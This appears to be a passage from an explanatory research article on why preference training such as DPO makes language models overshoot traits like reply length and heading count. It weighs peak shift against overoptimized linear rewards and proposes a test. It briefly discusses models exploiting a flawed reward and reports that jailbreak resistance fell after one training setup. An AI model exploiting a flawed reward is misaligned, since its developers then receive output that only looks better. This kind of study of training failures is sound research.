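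A control experiment supports the idea that the difference between the chosen and rejected replies matters. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct improved from 63.9 to 64.3 after training to prefer its own replies to those of a smaller Llama. From the same starting score, it fell to 63.2 when the researchers swapped the chosen and rejected replies. Both changes are small but in the predicted directions.

Geng and colleagues explain the effect with a proof for much simpler models. Training moves the student in the direction of the difference between the two teachers, toward the better one and away from the worse one. That direction leads toward the right answers because the better teacher is closer to them. The difference also includes the teachers' quirks, but in a model with many parameters, these are unlikely to line up with the student's existing errors. If training continues too long, the quirks can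 outweigh the benefit.

The results don't look much like peak shift. In pigeons and rats, the shift is usually larger when the S− is close to the S+. Tülu's gains grew as the quality gap between the two replies widened, then leveled off once the gap reached about 0.55 points on a five-point scale. But a wider gap also makes it more certain that the chosen reply is the better one, so this comparison is only suggestive.

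The same training may also have amplified a weakness. With the first pair of models in the table, Tülu's score for resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, fell from 90.1 to 74.7. Qwen2.5-3B resists jailbreaks less well than Qwen2.5-1.5B, so Geng and colleagues suspect that the difference between their replies taught Tülu to resist less. That can't be the whole explanation, because the score also fell to 82.0 with the Llama pair, whose larger model was more resistant, and to 79.1 with Tülu's original preference data.

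### Other explanations for overshoot

Some overshoot may occur because people prefer the more extreme style, and the ratings in PRISM-X and OpenAI's user tests give this some support, at least for first impressions. But that doesn't seem to explain the overshoot in Park and colleagues' data, where a preference for replies 5% longer led to replies twice as long. They also trained a model with an extra penalty on length. By the end of training, its replies were almost half as long as those of the ordinary DPO model, yet GPT-4 chose them more often. Since GPT-4 tends to favor long replies, the extra length evidently wasn't what made the replies better.

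Training too hard on a flawed reward explains this more easily. The reward is roughly accurate for the replies people compared but wrong for the longer ones training produces. The simplest case is the score that rises in a straight line with length.

Selecting top-scoring replies is another possible cause of overshoot, and it can lengthen replies without any change to the model. If a developer has the original model in the length example write several replies and keeps the longest, the kept reply averages about 251 words with 4 replies, 288 with 16 and 325 with 100. Training a model to imitate the selected replies would make it write longer replies by default. Unlike a straight-line reward with a weak penalty, one round of selection can't produce replies that the original model would never write.

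The training method can add its own length bias. *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2024) notes that DPO adds up the changes in log-probability across all of a reply's tokens. Suppose training raises every token's log-probability by 0.01. If the chosen reply has 200 tokens and the rejected one has 100, the gap between their totals widens by 1, even though the model has learned nothing about which reply is better. If the lengths are reversed, the gap narrows by 1. Comparing an equal number of tokens from each reply made the researchers' models less wordy. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) reports that another correction shortened replies by 10% to 40% while improving results.

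Some overshoot occurs even without rejected replies. When Geng and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct to imitate replies with nine headings, its average rose from 5.9 headings per reply to 24.6. A few replies with very many headings might have raised the average. Peak shift can't be the cause, because the training had no rejected replies to serve as the S−.

### Moving the negative examples

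The explanations predict different results when the rejected replies have too much of the rewarded trait instead of too little. Suppose a developer trains three copies of a model that normally writes about 200 words. The chosen replies always have 200 words. The rejected replies have 150 words in the first run, 250 in the second, and an equal mix of the two in the third.

| Explanation | Rejected replies shorter | Rejected replies longer | Rejected replies on both sides |
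|---|---|---|---|
| Peak shift | Slightly over 200 words | Slightly under 200 | About 200 |
| Straight-line reward pushed too far | Far over 200 | Far under 200 | About 200, because no slope fits both kinds of pair |
| Raters prefer long replies | No overshoot, because raters didn't choose these pairs | No overshoot | No overshoot |
| Selection with an existing score that favors length | Longer | Longer | Longer |

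A reversal would count against the last two explanations, but it wouldn't distinguish peak shift from a straight-line reward. To tell those two apart, the developer would also have to weaken the penalty. The average length should then settle near a peak just beyond 200 words if peak shift is the cause, but keep moving if the reward is a straight line. If the developer retrained the selection score on the new pairs, selection would also reverse, but only within the lengths that the original model sometimes writes.

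Nobody seems to have published this exact test on a language model. The closest is Geng and colleagues' experiment with headings, where swapping the chosen and rejected replies turned a huge increase in headings into a decrease. Both peak shift and a linear reward predict that reversal. But with three headings in the chosen reply, peak shift should have produced only slightly more than three, so the huge increase looks much more like the result of a rule that more headings are always better. The swap also changed both the positive and negative examples, so the test is incomplete.

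Lu and colleagues also came close to isolating the effect of length. They split an ordinary preference dataset into 27,000 pairs in which the chosen reply was longer and 27,000 in which it was shorter. DPO's implicit rewards developed differently on the two sets, but the sets contained different prompts and replies, so length was not the only difference between them. The newer reward models that penalize long answers are also consistent with a reversal, although they differ from the older one in more than their training data.

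The number of headings would be a better trait for the full test than length, because DPO's sum over tokens could make the two directions of length unequal even if the model responded equally to both. The missing run would keep a reply with three headings as the chosen one and use a reply with four as the rejected one. Peak shift predicts that the trained model would use slightly fewer than three headings, while a straight-line rule predicts close to none. Testing warmth would be closer to the warmth study, but it would need raters who can reliably place replies on a scale from blunt to gushing.
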